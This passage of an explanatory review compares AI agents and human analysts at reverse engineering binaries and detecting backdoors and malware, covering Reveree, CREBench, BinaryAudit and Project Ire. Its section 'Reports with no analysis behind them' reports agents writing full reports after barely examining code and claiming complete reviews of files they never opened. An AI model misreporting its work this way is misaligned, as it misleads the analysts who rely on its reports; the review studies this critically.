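Reveree also sorts each action into a type, such as reading code, running the program or writing a script, and compares how solved and failed runs on NYU-CTF spent their time. The comparison uses a measure called Cliff's delta:

δ = *P*(solved run scores higher) − *P*(failed run scores higher)

Both probabilities refer to a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one failed run. For the share of commands that repeat an earlier command, δ was between −0.36 and −0.48. Leaving aside ties, the failed run had the larger share in roughly 70% of pairs. Failed runs also reanalysed the whole program more often and spent more of their time running it. Solved runs were more likely to go straight from reading code to writing a script.

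Repeating commands is a useful warning sign for anyone supervising an agent, but it may not be what makes runs fail. Agents stop once they solve a challenge, so failed runs have far more time to repeat commands. On NYU-CTF, failed runs lasted a median of 12.2 minutes, compared with 1.9 for solved ones. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a study of 9,374 runs by software-writing agents in which longer runs failed more often overall, but the relationship reversed once the researchers accounted for difficulty. Chen and colleagues similarly treat the long debugging sessions in their failed runs as a symptom of an agent that has already gone wrong.

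*Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, examines the reasoning behind such failures in more depth. The researchers gave 24 challenges from 2025 competitions to Claude Code with Opus 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro. Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge. They also ran Claude Code and Codex without a decompiler, for five set-ups in total.

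ChatGPT solved 19 challenges, Claude Code 15 and Codex 14. Two people read the logs of the failures and identified four weaknesses. The counts below total their labels across the five set-ups, and a failure can have more than one label.

| Weakness | What happens | Failures, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan persistence | The agent keeps using a method that isn't working | 26 |
| Context limitation | The agent loses track of earlier evidence in a long run | 16 |
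| Over-trust in observations | The agent treats a tool's output or its own guess as fact | 13 |
| Training bias | The agent forces unfamiliar code into a familiar pattern | 7 |

The repeated commands in Reveree are consistent with plan persistence. For example, some agents tried symbolic execution on a program with far too many possible paths, and kept using it after it had stopped making progress.

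Over-trust is more dangerous for an analyst because it can produce a confident wrong answer. In one challenge, the decompiler's output suggested that a function checked the input. The function never ran, but several agents worked out a "solution" from it. In another, several runs identified the wrong cipher from familiar-looking constants. When agents met evidence that contradicted an early conclusion, they tended to explain it away. An agent that had mislabelled `withdraw` as `log_error` could likewise dismiss the missing log message as a minor oddity instead of checking the name.

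Claude Code solved 17 challenges without the decompiler, two more than with it, and Codex solved 14 either way. In one program that used C++ error handling to control its calculations, the decompiler's pseudocode obscured the details that mattered, and Claude Code succeeded only when it had to read the disassembly. A difference of two challenges could easily be chance, but the result supports ioma8's impression that agents can manage with plain disassembly.

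The counts are only a rough guide to how common each weakness is. The 41 failures come from 12 challenges, and 15 of them come from three challenges that no set-up solved. The two evaluators settled their disagreements by discussion, and the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed. Many of the programs also contained protection designed to cause this kind of failure, so the mix of weaknesses may differ in ordinary software.

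### Is it a limit of competence?

In Reveree, half of the 852 failed runs ended when the agent had spent its budget, a quarter when it gave up, and 19% when it reached the maximum number of planning rounds. If an agent fails because it runs out of money or time, giving it more should help. Benkraouda and colleagues relaxed these limits and retried the failed runs.

| Change | Failures retried | Rescued |
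|---|---|---|
| Codex, encouraged to persist | 47 | 15% |
| Codex, encouraged to persist and not to give up | 41 | 10% |
| Opus 4.7, $5 instead of $3 per challenge | 28 | 14% |
| GPT-5, $5 instead of $3 per challenge | 29 | 10% |
| GPT-5, 50 planning rounds instead of 30 | 9 | 11% |

Most of the remaining runs used up the larger allowance or hit a different limit. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that competence, not resources, limited the models. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues doubled the step and token limits for three models on ten challenges, average scores rose by less than two points out of 100.

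These results show that a little more money rarely turns a failure into a success. The wider conclusion is less secure, partly because Reveree tried each combination of model, prompt and challenge only once. Some of the rescued runs might have succeeded on a second attempt with the old limits. If so, the extra money helped even less than the table suggests, but those challenges were also within the model's ability all along. Single attempts also make the rankings less reliable, including GPT-5's lead over the newer GPT-5.4, which was six percentage points, or about five challenges.

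The increases were also small. GPT-5.6 Sol spent an average of $42.50 per binary in the public SRE-Bench tests, and in the internal tests it did far better at maximum reasoning effort than at medium. More reasoning had mixed effects in Reveree. On a subset of NYU-CTF, Codex improved from 24% to 34% and GPT-5 from 36% to 44% as reasoning effort rose from the default setting to the highest. Opus 4.7 fell from 48% to 45%, possibly because longer reasoning uses up a $3 budget in fewer steps. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tested agents on a broader set of security challenges, found that success rose with spending, but very unevenly.

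Changing the prompt helped more than changing the budget. When Benkraouda and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to write out its reasoning before each action, a method called ReAct, its solve rate on NYU-CTF rose from 34% to 46%. Across the four models they tested this way, ReAct also reduced the number of times an agent reanalysed the whole program from about three per run to one. The model knew the same things with both prompts, so at least some of the failures came from how it approached the task.

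Results also depend on the agent software. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on their 48 hardest challenges in three agent systems. The model found the accepted input in 52% of them with OpenAI's Codex, but in only 33% with D-CIPHER, the system used for all the Reveree results. The paper is inconsistent about whether these figures come from one attempt or three, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a model that appears to have reached its limit in D-CIPHER may do better in another system.

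The limit has probably also moved since these tests. Strong agents in *Humans vs. Machines* mostly fetched new code instead of rereading old code, unlike the failed runs in Reveree. GPT-6 Astra solved most of the SRE-Bench binaries, which is consistent with the older models having lacked competence. But Reveree's tests include no GPT-6 model, so they can't show whether Astra's remaining failures still begin when it has to recognise an algorithm.

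## Agents and human analysts on the same binaries

CREBench is one of the few benchmarks that include results from human experts on the same programs, which makes the agents' scores easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues gave three experts 48 cryptography challenges, and the experts scored 92 out of 100. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 64, even though its score includes easier versions of the challenges and counts the best of three attempts. However, the experts had up to two hours per challenge and could look things up online, while the models had to stop after 30 rounds.

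Two linked studies allow a closer comparison and reach a different result. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues measured how much a language model helps people understand a binary. In *Humans vs. Machines*, from October 2026, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues gave the same binaries to agents working alone.

### Scoring what people understood

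Basque and colleagues recruited 24 self-described experts, who averaged six years of experience, and 24 self-described novices, who averaged two. All analysed two stripped programs, each with 26 functions and about 450 lines of C. RPC is a server that accepts encoded, compressed and encrypted commands, and Secrets is an encrypted file manager. Both have flaws that expose a protected file, and participants had to explain in writing how someone could read it. They worked in IDA Pro and could not run the programs or use a debugger.

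Each participant had a model's help with one of the two programs, chosen at random. They could right-click on a function and ask the model to summarise it, name it, rename its variables, identify a known algorithm or look for vulnerabilities. They could also ask questions in a chat window. The default model was GPT-4o, and the alternatives, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were released around the same time. The sessions lasted 109 hours in total and included 1,517 requests to a model.

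Two researchers scored each written explanation against seven checkpoints, worth one point each.

| RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|
| Identifies the operation that reads the file | Mentions that the program manages files |
| Finds the administrator's login | Mentions that it can encrypt them |
| Notices that the random numbers depend on the time | Finds the stored password hashes |
| Mentions that the data is encrypted | Notices that the encryption keys are weak |
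| Names the Base64 encoding | Finds the flaw that exposes other users' files |
| Names the run-length compression | Names the AES cipher |
| Names the TEA cipher | Names the DJB2 hash |

A fully correct solution earned an eighth point, which partly made up for details that a participant had understood but not named. The two researchers agreed on 98% of the points. Experts averaged 4.8 points across both programs, and novices averaged 3.1.

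### Large gains for novices, small ones for experts

The study's main measure is the *understanding rate*, the score divided by the time taken in minutes. With a model's help, novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07, an increase of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates. This brought them close to the experts, whose rate was about 0.08 and hardly changed with a model's help.

A rate can rise because people understand more or because they finish sooner, and the paper doesn't separate the two. Someone who earns 3 points in 30 minutes has a higher rate than someone who earns 7 points in 100 minutes, but knows much less about the program. So the result doesn't mean that novices understood twice as much.

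With a model's help, experts spent less than half as long on four functions that implement standard algorithms, such as TEA and Base64 decoding, but more than three times as long on two functions with custom logic. Basque and colleagues interpret this as experts putting the time they saved into the harder code.

The models' suggested names show a similar difference. On 13 functions that implement known algorithms, the models' names were right 85% of the time and people's 66%. On the other 37 functions, the models were right 57% of the time and people 65%. Standard algorithms often contain distinctive constants. In an example from the slides for *Decompiling the Synergy*, a model identified TEA from pseudocode with no meaningful names. The code repeatedly adds 1,640,531,527 to a 32-bit number, which is equivalent to subtracting the constant specified in TEA's design.

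Participants also recorded more names, types and comments when they had a model's help. The average rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. Participants who wrote more of these themselves tended to score higher, but there was no such relationship for those written by models. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces an analyst to decide what a function does. Another possible explanation is that people who already understand a program have more to write down.

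After the study, 44 of the 48 participants agreed that the model had helped them understand functions faster. Those 44 must have included at least 20 of the 24 experts, even though the experts' overall rate had barely changed.

The most successful participants mostly asked the model about a function when they first saw it. The ten with the lowest understanding rates made about twice as many requests per function as the ten with the highest. This doesn't show that repeated questions reduce understanding, since people may ask again because they are stuck.

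### A buffer overflow that did not exist

Three participants reported buffer overflows in RPC that did not exist. Each had asked a model to look for vulnerabilities, and its output described an overflow in a different function each time. The participants spent at least three times as long as average on those functions, and according to the slides, all three submitted a wrong solution early. An expert rejected a model's claim of a use-after-free (UAF), a flaw in which a program uses memory it has already released: "It said there was a UAF, but it's not."

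According to the slides, the researchers found three hallucinations in 1,517 responses, or less than 1%. This understates the risk because they found these cases by reading the participants' explanations, so the count would leave out any false claim that a participant rejected, such as the use-after-free. Participants also used the vulnerability feature only 34 times, so about one in eleven of those requests led someone to report a flaw that wasn't there.

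One possible cause is that the feature gave the model the pseudocode of only one function. Suppose a function in the payment program copies a customer's name into the 16-byte field, and its only caller has already rejected names that don't fit. The copy is safe, but without the caller's code, a model could reasonably flag a possible overflow. The paper doesn't report whether this happened in RPC.

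In *Decompiling the Synergy*, 20 of the 96 explanations contained mistakes, and ten of those came from participants working without a model. Models didn't increase the number of explanations with mistakes, but only people who used them reported flaws that didn't exist. A plain-language summary of the paper says that false suggestions from models misled participants in about 20% of sessions, which doesn't match the paper.

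These results describe models from 2024 and 2025, which answered questions about code that a person had chosen. Some analysts now work very differently. Hex-Rays' *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration*, written by the makers of a tool for sharing analysis, describes a recent qualifying round for a hacking competition. Nobody on the writer's team had a decompiler open. They all ran Codex, which operated IDA Pro while they suggested approaches and rejected exploits that didn't work. This is only one team's experience, but when analysts work this way, an agent's ability to understand a program on its own matters more than its ability to answer questions.

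### Nine models and the ten best analysts

Doria and colleagues connected nine models to IDA Pro through an MCP server with 61 tools. As in the human study, the agents could read the programs but not run them. Each model analysed each program five times, without extended reasoning or any advice on strategy, and wrote a report. GPT-5.1 then scored the reports against the seven checkpoints.

For each program, the human reference group was the ten participants with the highest understanding rates. The rate was used only to select the group, and the comparison with the agents used scores, regardless of time.

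| | RPC (out of 7) | Secrets (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

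An ordinary significance test can't establish that an agent is as good as a person, because it may fail to find a difference simply because there were too few runs. Doria and colleagues instead used a *non-inferiority test*, which starts from the assumption that the agent is at least one point worse. If

*D* = agent's average score − people's average score

then the agent passes only if the data make a *D* of −1 or lower very unlikely.

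On RPC, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 6.6 and the ten people 6.7, so *D* was −0.1. Based on the published variation between runs and between people, the true difference is unlikely to be below about −0.6. This rules out a gap of a whole point, so the model passes. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs, and the other six models passed on neither.

The three successful models were also 7.2 times as fast as the ten people on RPC and 4.2 times as fast on Secrets. On average, the models took 10.5 minutes on RPC, compared with 75.0 for the people, and 11.1 minutes on Secrets, compared with 46.6.

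### How much the comparison can bear

A report can pass the test without solving the task, because all checkpoints count equally. Missing the flaw in Secrets can lose a report one point, the same as omitting the name of a hash function.

The scoring may also favour agents because it rewards what someone writes down. People often leave out details that seem obvious to them, while models tend to write long reports that include them. The eighth point in the human study partly corrected for this, but the comparison with agents leaves it out.

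The automatic grader, GPT-5.1, is a smaller concern. It agreed with the consensus of three people on 94.5% of 200 checkpoint decisions. Random mistakes would mostly average out, but a consistent preference for the way models write would favour the agents over the human analysts.

The ranking appears to include all 48 human participants on each program. About half of them had a model's help, so some of the top ten probably did too.

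Contamination is harder to rule out. The programs and their source code were public before some of the models finished training. Doria and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the rubrics and model solutions stayed private. But *Decompiling the Synergy* lists the checkpoints and explains the flaws in both programs, so training on that paper could have shown a model what to look for. The successful agents did read most of the code, which suggests they didn't rely on memory alone.

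The two programs also cover very little of what analysts do. They have no protection against reverse engineering, and neither study tests whether an agent can use a debugger. GPT-6 Astra's results on the much larger programs that Spence and colleagues used in SRE-Bench suggest that strong performance isn't limited to tiny programs, but the benchmark has no human scores for comparison.

### Reports with no analysis behind them

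Seventeen of the 90 runs scored zero. In 12 of them (70.6%), the agent made at most two useful tool calls and then wrote a full report. It had hardly looked at the program, so it had to invent what it described. All 12 runs came from open-weight models, which anyone can download. In the other five, the agent used the tools more but either learned nothing useful or never submitted an answer.

Benkraouda and colleagues traced failed runs on hard challenges. Most of these runs reached the stage of disassembling or decompiling the code, but many ended before it. A third of the failed agents' tool calls fetched text strings, while nearly a third of the commercial models' calls decompiled functions.

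Almost all the zero scores came from RPC. Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.3 scored zero in all ten of their runs on that program, and GPT-OSS's average of 0.2 implies four more zeros. On Secrets, an agent could earn two points by saying that the program manages files and can encrypt them, which it could probably guess from the program's text. Llama scored 2 in all five of its runs there. Some reports on Secrets may therefore have avoided a zero with little analysis.

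The commercial models always examined the code, but the programs were small. On longer tasks, such models also claim work they haven't done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of documents or source code. The files fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, yet in 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap in its report. That share ranged across models from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

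Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Requiring an agent to delegate work to other agents made complete reviews more common, but most incomplete reviews were still misleading.

Smyth and colleagues didn't use binaries, and they designed their tasks to demand thorough reading, so the rates may differ in reverse engineering. The risk is similar, though. If an agent has read 200 of a program's 2,300 functions and reports "no unsafe copies found", the report may be correct for those 200, but an analyst would reasonably take it to cover the whole program.

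An analyst can catch the worst cases by comparing the report with the tool log. If the report describes a function that the agent never opened, nothing in the log supports the description. Claims that go beyond the results of a test the agent did run are harder to catch. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a report state exactly what each action established. For the payment program, the report would state that "`withdraw` returned −1 for a balance of 50 and an amount of 60", which the log can confirm, rather than make the broader claim that "`withdraw` rejects overdrafts".

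### Source code, pseudocode and disassembly

Doria and colleagues then tested whether the agents had trouble reading code or finding it. In one experiment, the agents used the same tools, but the decompiler returned the original source code instead of pseudocode. In others, the agents had no tools and received the entire program in the prompt, as disassembly or as pseudocode from one of four decompilers. The table shows how average scores changed from the original runs.

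| What the model received | Open-weight: RPC | Open-weight: Secrets | Commercial: RPC | Commercial: Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code, through the tools | +0.67 | +0.77 | +1.07 | +0.20 |
| All pseudocode from IDA | +2.73 | +1.37 | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| All pseudocode from Ghidra | +2.60 | +0.57 | +0.60 | −0.53 |
| All pseudocode from angr | +2.17 | +0.50 | +1.47 | +0.20 |
| All pseudocode from r2dec | +0.80 | −0.03 | +0.67 | −0.53 |
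| All disassembly from IDA | +0.43 | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.87 |

The open-weight models gained far more on RPC from having all the pseudocode at once than from source code they still had to request. Source code is much easier to read because it has the original names and types, so the models probably had more trouble choosing what to fetch and putting it together than reading it.

Gemma 4 is the clearest example. Its average on RPC rose from 3.2 to 6.8 with IDA's pseudocode, and to a perfect 7.0 with Ghidra's. These were the only two cases in which a model improved significantly and also passed the comparison with the ten best people. With 31 billion parameters, Gemma 4 is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. But the gain depends on the whole program fitting in the prompt, and Gemma 4 made no comparable improvement on Secrets.

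Doria and colleagues report no significant change for the commercial models as a group, but two of the three had almost no room to improve on RPC. GPT-5.5 Pro could gain at most 0.2 points and Claude Opus 4.8 at most 0.4. The group gained 1.07 on average from source code, so Gemini 2.5 Pro must have gained at least 2.6. Better code may therefore have helped the one commercial model with much room to improve.

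Giving the models complete disassembly did not reliably improve their results. This doesn't show that they can't read it, because the experiment also took away the tools and pseudocode that the agents normally used. Having everything in one place may have offset the difficulty of reading instructions. The same models did much better with complete pseudocode, so the form of the code still mattered.

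### Jumping between functions

The best agents and the best people read similar amounts of each program but moved through it differently. People usually went from a function to one that it calls or one that calls it, and they kept returning to functions they had already seen. Agents jumped between unconnected functions and rarely went back, a pattern that Doria and colleagues call *greedy fetching*.

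The table compares the median for the three successful models with the median for the ten best people who worked without a model's help.

| | RPC: agents | RPC: people | Secrets: agents | Secrets: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that were jumps | 82% | 7% | 74% | 31% |
| Functions viewed | 96% | 93% | 88% | 94% |
| Views of a function already seen | 8% | 86% | 6% | 77% |

In the payment program, a person might read `withdraw`, open its caller to see where the amount comes from, and then return to `withdraw`. An agent might read `withdraw`, then the login code, then the code that saves accounts, and work out the connections afterwards.

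Agents may reconsider what they have read despite their low revisit rate, because a function's text stays in their context once they fetch it, and they can consult it again without calling a tool. A person has to bring the function back onto the screen, which the study records as another visit. The agents' revisit rate therefore measures how often they fetch code again, which may have little to do with how carefully they think about it.

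The agents' reliance on context also showed in the best runs, where they never renamed a function or added a comment, although the tools allowed both. This keeps wrong names out of the database, but a colleague who opens the file later finds none of the agent's work there.

Agents viewed fewer functions when the code was clearer. With source code, the share of functions that the three models viewed fell from 89% to 65% on RPC and from 73% to 33% on Secrets, while their scores stayed about the same. Agents thus seem to read broadly partly because the code is unclear, and better decompilers could make them cheaper to run even where they don't make them more accurate.

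### When a program is too large to read whole

It is easy to read almost all of a program with 26 functions. In the original runs, no model used more than about 14% of its context window on average, so lack of space doesn't explain the failures. To find out when space would become a problem, Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real Windows and Linux binaries and counted the tokens.

Pseudocode filled or exceeded even a million-token context window for 1.9% of Linux system binaries and 39.1% of Windows application binaries, with the other two groups in between. For the small models that run on one graphics processor, the share for Windows applications was 66.6%. Disassembly took up about twice as much space as pseudocode, which is a practical reason to prefer pseudocode even for models that read instructions well.

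These shares probably understate how often an agent would run out of room if it read everything. A binary that fills 95% of the window counts as fitting, but leaves little space for instructions, tool results and reasoning. An application may also consist of several binaries that depend on each other. But many questions don't require reading the whole program. An analyst who wants to know how a program checks passwords may need to read only a few dozen functions.

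The obvious workaround, analysing the code one piece at a time, breaks up sequences of calls and separates code from the definitions it depends on, as Radey, West and Fawaz (2026) point out in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*. If one piece checks the length of a customer's name and another copies the name, a model reading only the second piece could report an overflow that doesn't exist, even if its context window holds a million tokens.

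## Deciding whether a file is malicious: BinaryAudit and Project Ire

An antivirus product has to decide whether a file is malicious, then block it or let it run. It can miss a malicious file or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. How useful its verdicts are depends on how often it makes each mistake and on what share of the files it checks are malicious.

### Backdoors in real servers

In February 2026 Quesma, a company that evaluates AI models, released BinaryAudit, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find a *backdoor* (code that gives an attacker hidden access) in a compiled program. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) describe adding backdoors by hand to the source code of four open-source programs (the web server lighttpd, the network address server dnsmasq, the remote login server Dropbear and the load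 balancer Sozu) and compiling the result. They made little effort to disguise the backdoors and expected a skilled reverse engineer to spot them fairly easily.

The agent gets the binary, the free tools Ghidra and Radare2, and standard command-line utilities. In most of the backdoor tasks it has to give the address of the function that contains the backdoor, so correctly guessing that a backdoor exists is not enough. In the others it receives several binaries and has to say which ones contain malicious code. These tasks were no easier, although Grabowski and colleagues had expected them to be.

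Of the 33 tasks, 19 involve malicious code, eight use clean files, and six only check that the agent can operate the tools. The benchmark excludes Go programs because the free tools handle them badly. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load one 50-megabyte Go server and then returned incorrect data, while IDA Pro produced usable code in five minutes.

### The backdoor that Claude explained away

One of the lighttpd backdoors runs commands that an attacker sends in a web request. Claude Opus 4.5 found it within five minutes. It first searched the files for suspicious text and found nothing. It then listed the library functions that each file imports and noticed `popen`, which runs shell commands. It looked up the function that calls `popen`, decompiled it, and checked that the main program uses it. The function's name, `li_check_debug_header`, was still visible, and Claude cited it as a reason for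 suspicion. Part of this success came from that name, which a stripped binary would often lack.

Claude Opus 4.6 failed on a similar backdoor in dnsmasq. The seven added lines of C take text from a network packet and run it as a command. Claude found the string `/bin/sh`, traced it to the right function and saw the call that runs the command. It then decided this was probably dnsmasq's normal script feature and moved on.

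The explanation was plausible because dnsmasq does have such a feature, and Claude used its knowledge of the real program to justify the call. The call is harmless if an administrator wrote the command in a settings file, but if the command arrives in a packet, a stranger on the network can control the machine. Claude never checked where the command came from. Nishizaka and colleagues saw the same habit in competition challenges.

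Claude might have found the backdoor on another attempt. In Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6*, the model solved seven of the eight dnsmasq backdoor tasks at least once in three attempts, but only two of them all three times.

Other agents never reached the malicious code. The programs have hundreds or thousands of functions, and a backdoor may take up a dozen lines. Grabowski and colleagues watched agents decompile functions more or less at random, or suspect legitimate libraries and use up their context window auditing them. A human analyst would more likely start with the code that handles data from the network.

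Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake and reported a backdoor that didn't exist. It claimed that one server would run any text a user supplied for the setting `max-cache-ttl`. The source code reads this setting as a number and never runs it. Gemini's report gives 312 both as the setting's number in a list and as the position in memory where its value is stored, so the error may come from confusing the two. An analyst with only the binary would have needed some time to rule the claim out.

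### Half the backdoors, and some that weren't there

When BinaryAudit launched, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection rate, 49%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 37%. Across all models, 28% of runs on clean files ended in a false alarm. Quesma's leaderboard, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, has since grown to 26 models, but the best detection rate is still 49%.

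| Model | Backdoor tasks solved | False alarms on clean files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, highest effort | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 14% | 0% |

Opus 4.6 failed six of its 24 runs on clean files, and counting each failure as a false alarm gives the 25% rate. The same calculation with the data in Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gemini-3.1-pro-preview* gives the published 17% for Gemini.

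Opus raised six false alarms, five of them in its six runs on clean copies of Dropbear. Dropbear is a remote login server, which checks passwords and runs commands for people elsewhere on the network, so even a clean copy does much of what a backdoor does. Opus also did best on the three tasks in which Dropbear's login check is broken, succeeding in four of nine attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2-Codex failed all of theirs. Success required naming the right function. But because Opus flagged clean copies so often, its alarms about Dropbear are weak evidence until someone has checked the function it names.

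GPT-5.2-Codex looks much better for practical use because it found nearly as many backdoors with no false alarms. Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.2-codex-xhigh* lists eight clean files, each with a perfect record. But 24 runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 12%. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical malware detector needs a rate below 0.001%. Confirming that would take about 300,000 clean files without a false alarm.

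A model can get a low false-alarm rate by reporting very little. In Quesma's *BinaryAudit/gpt-5.4-high*, GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 86% of the backdoors. More reasoning helped GPT-5.2-Codex, which solved 9% of the backdoor tasks at its default reasoning setting and 46% at its highest.

GPT-5.4, from March 2026, is the newest model on the leaderboard, so these rates probably understate what agents can do now. GPT-6 Astra's results on the SRE-Bench malware tasks don't show how well it can tell malicious files from harmless ones, because every program in those tasks was malicious. Quesma has published all the BinaryAudit tasks, so future scores may be contaminated.

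### How Project Ire builds a case

Project Ire, a prototype that Microsoft announced in August 2025, is an agent that classifies files without any information about where they came from. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, automated tools first identify the file's type, its structure and the parts worth examining. The frameworks angr and Ghidra then work out which blocks of code can follow which, and Ire organises what it learns around the resulting map. The language model goes through the important functions using several decompilers, a documentation search and sandboxes that analyse memory. It summarises each function and adds the result to a "chain of evidence" that a person can inspect later. Finally, it writes a report and labels the file malicious or benign.

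Before giving a verdict, Ire can call a *validator*, which compares the claims in its report with the chain of evidence. The validator also uses statements written by Microsoft's reverse engineers. In one test, on a tool for disabling antivirus software, Ire correctly identified the code that searches for antivirus programs and shuts them down. It described another function as a defence against debugging, but the validator marked that claim as unsupported. The function checks a value and triggers an interrupt if the value is wrong. Windows programs use one of the interrupts it triggers to stop immediately after detecting memory corruption, so the function may have been an ordinary safety check. The verdict was still correct because it was based on the antivirus code.

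Ire needs this kind of check because malware verdicts have no automatic test like the file comparison used for decoders. Many behaviours, such as resisting reverse engineering, occur in both malicious and legitimate software.

The validator can reject a claim that lacks evidence, but it can't supply evidence that the agent never collected. In the dnsmasq case, Claude recorded the suspicious call accurately but didn't check where the command came from. A validator would have caught this error only if it required proof for innocent explanations as well as for accusations.

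The record also helps when Ire and a human expert disagree, because the expert can follow the agent's reasoning step by step and may be able to find out who is right. In Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, said that the agent had contradicted a human expert in several cases and turned out to be correct.

### Easy drivers and hard files

Microsoft reports three rates for Ire. *Recall* is the share of malicious files that Ire flags, *precision* is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless files that Ire flags.

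| | Windows drivers | Hard files from production |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 4% |

Drivers are programs that let Windows control hardware. The malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers use to get around security controls, and the harmless ones came from Windows Update. The hard files were nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems had failed to classify and an expert had yet to review. These files were all newer than the training data of Ire's models, so the models can't have memorized them.

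Microsoft doesn't give the proportion of malicious files in either set, but the other rates imply it. If *m* is that proportion, *r* is recall, *f* is the false-positive rate and *P* is precision, then

*P* = *mr* / (*mr* + (1 − *m*)*f*)

Solving for *m* gives about 55% for both sets, so the hard set would have contained roughly 2,200 malicious files. Ire flagged about 580 of them, along with about 70 harmless files, and called the remaining 3,350 or so benign. Around 1,640 of those, or about half, were malicious, compared with 55% of the whole hard set. A "benign" verdict on a hard file is therefore only weak evidence that the file is harmless.

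Ire later identified a malicious file that most security products missed. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* (June 2026) describes how the agent analysed a variant of LOTUSLITE, a Windows backdoor, using only its decompiler-based tools. When Microsoft picked up the file in late May, one of 72 security vendors on the scanning site VirusTotal flagged it, and a week later seven of 70 did. Ire judged it malicious in a single run, and its account of the program's behaviour matched what another security company had published about the same malware family.

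One function in the file had a name that suggested it removed a network driver, but it made the malware start with Windows. Ire's output mentioned the suspicious name but did not describe the program as intercepting network traffic. Shen and colleagues found that names like this often mislead models reading source code. But Microsoft found the file by searching for ones that behaved like LOTUSLITE, so this single success doesn't justify revising the recall of 0.26.

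### Good verdicts from shallow clues

A model can also classify files accurately without understanding much of their code. In *MARS*, Choi (2026) gave six models a summary of each of 1,195 Windows and Linux binaries. The summaries included features such as imported functions, text strings and digital signatures, but no decompiled code. On the Windows files, the models on average flagged 91% of the malicious ones and cleared 94% of the harmless ones.

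Choi then trained a simple classifier on five properties of each file: the processor type, the size, how random the bytes looked, whether it was packed (compressed or encrypted) and whether it was signed. The classifier scored about 94% on both measures. On Linux files, the models beat it by only two points on the average of the two measures. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on files from the same collection, but its score still shows how much the malicious and harmless files differed in these basic properties. For example, 88% of the 32-bit Windows programs for Intel-type processors were malicious, compared with 14% of the 64-bit ones.

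The malicious and harmless files in Microsoft's driver set also came from different places, so similar differences may have helped Ire. This is less of a concern with the hard files, which all came from the same queue.

Choi also tested whether models do better when they don't make the final decision. The model listed its observations and rated their severity, and a fixed formula added up the ratings to reach a verdict. All six models were less accurate this way, by 4 to 21 percentage points, but an analyst can see which observations produced the verdict and can change the formula later without running the model again. Ire keeps a record of its evidence but lets the model weigh it, which may be the better compromise.

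When a model does read the code, the choice of decompiler can change the verdict. In *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, Efe and Raina (2026) gave five small models pseudocode for 100 programs, half of them malicious. GPT-5.4 mini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.72 with Ghidra, 0.61 with RetDec and 0.80 with both. Most of the errors were missed malware, and a second decompiler sometimes showed behaviour that the first had obscured. This supports Ire's use of several decompilers. However, some of the gain may have come from an instruction, given only in the combined prompt, to call a program malicious if either decompiler's output was convincing.

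### Ten malicious files among 10,000

In most of these tests, about half the files were malicious. The proportion is far lower on an ordinary computer or company network, so a larger share of alarms there would be false if the detector's error rates stayed the same.

Suppose a company scans 10,000 files, of which 10 are malicious. With Ire's rates for drivers, the calculation is:

True alarms = 10 × 0.83 = 8.3

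False alarms = 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8

Share of alarms that are true = 8.3 / (8.3 + 199.8) = 4%

Ire's precision was 98% in Microsoft's test but is 4% here, even though it is just as good at telling malicious files from harmless ones. Precision is lower because only 10 of the 10,000 files here are malicious, so false alarms from the other 9,990 far outnumber correct detections.

| Rates used | Malicious files caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
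|---|---|---|---|---|
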